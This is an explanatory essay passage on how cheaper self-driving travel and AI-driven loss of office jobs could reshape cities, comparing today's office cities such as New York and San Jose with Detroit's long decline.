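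In the standard model of a city, people make a fixed number of trips, so cheaper travel lets them live farther out. The result can reverse if they respond by making many more trips. Suppose someone makes 10 trips a week, each costing $10 in time and money, and self-driving cars halve that cost. If she then makes 15 trips, her weekly total falls from $100 to $75 and living close to things matters less to her. If she makes 25, the total rises to $125 and living close matters more. In general, cheaper travel favours density if the number of trips rises by a larger factor than the cost of each one falls.

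Glaeser thinks people have become more responsive to travel costs because more of their trips are optional and city centres increasingly provide entertainment. People in large, dense areas also spend more time travelling, so they gain more when that time becomes less of a burden. Shared cars also favour cities, because it's easier to find another passenger going the same way where there are more people.

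If AI reduced office work, a larger share of trips would be optional, which would strengthen the argument. Fewer commuters would also leave more room on the roads, although cheap self-driving cars could fill it again. This is a theoretical forecast. Glaeser expects regulation and existing infrastructure to limit the changes in Europe and the United States, and he expects the largest effects in East Asia and developing countries.

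### Is San Francisco the next Detroit?

Detroit lost population in every decade from 1950 to 2000. Its decline is good evidence of what can happen when a city loses the work it specialised in, but its position then differed in several ways from that of today's office cities.

Detroit depended on one industry, while New York has many, including banks, hospitals, universities and theatres. Berkes and colleagues found that variety usually makes a city's growth steadier. But AI could affect many office industries at once. Digital Planet estimates that between 15 and 19 percent of jobs are at risk in each of information, finance and professional services, which have helped to make New York rich. New York's variety therefore protects it mainly through industries that rely on in-person work. San Jose is more like Detroit because it depends heavily on technology.

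Firms moved much of the work that Detroit did to places with cheaper land and labour. AI could instead eliminate office jobs everywhere, in which case a city might shrink without another city taking its place. Graduates move between regions more readily than other workers do, so a laid-off analyst has a better chance of finding work elsewhere than a laid-off machinist had. But if other cities are laying off analysts too, moving may not help, and she may have to change occupation. When graduates can find work elsewhere, moving helps them but speeds up the decline of the city they leave.

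Job losses could also come much faster. Detroit declined over half a century, and many of its workers reached retirement before the worst of it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, more than a fifth of knowledge jobs disappear in under four years. No American city has lost jobs that fast across so many occupations, so the Rust Belt's history can't show how people would respond.

Office cities have a better record of recovery, because well-paid professionals kept places such as New York and Boston prosperous after factories closed and computers replaced many clerks. AI that did most office work would threaten those professional jobs. The cities would then need to sell something else to the rest of the world, or rely on the income and spending of people who choose to be there.
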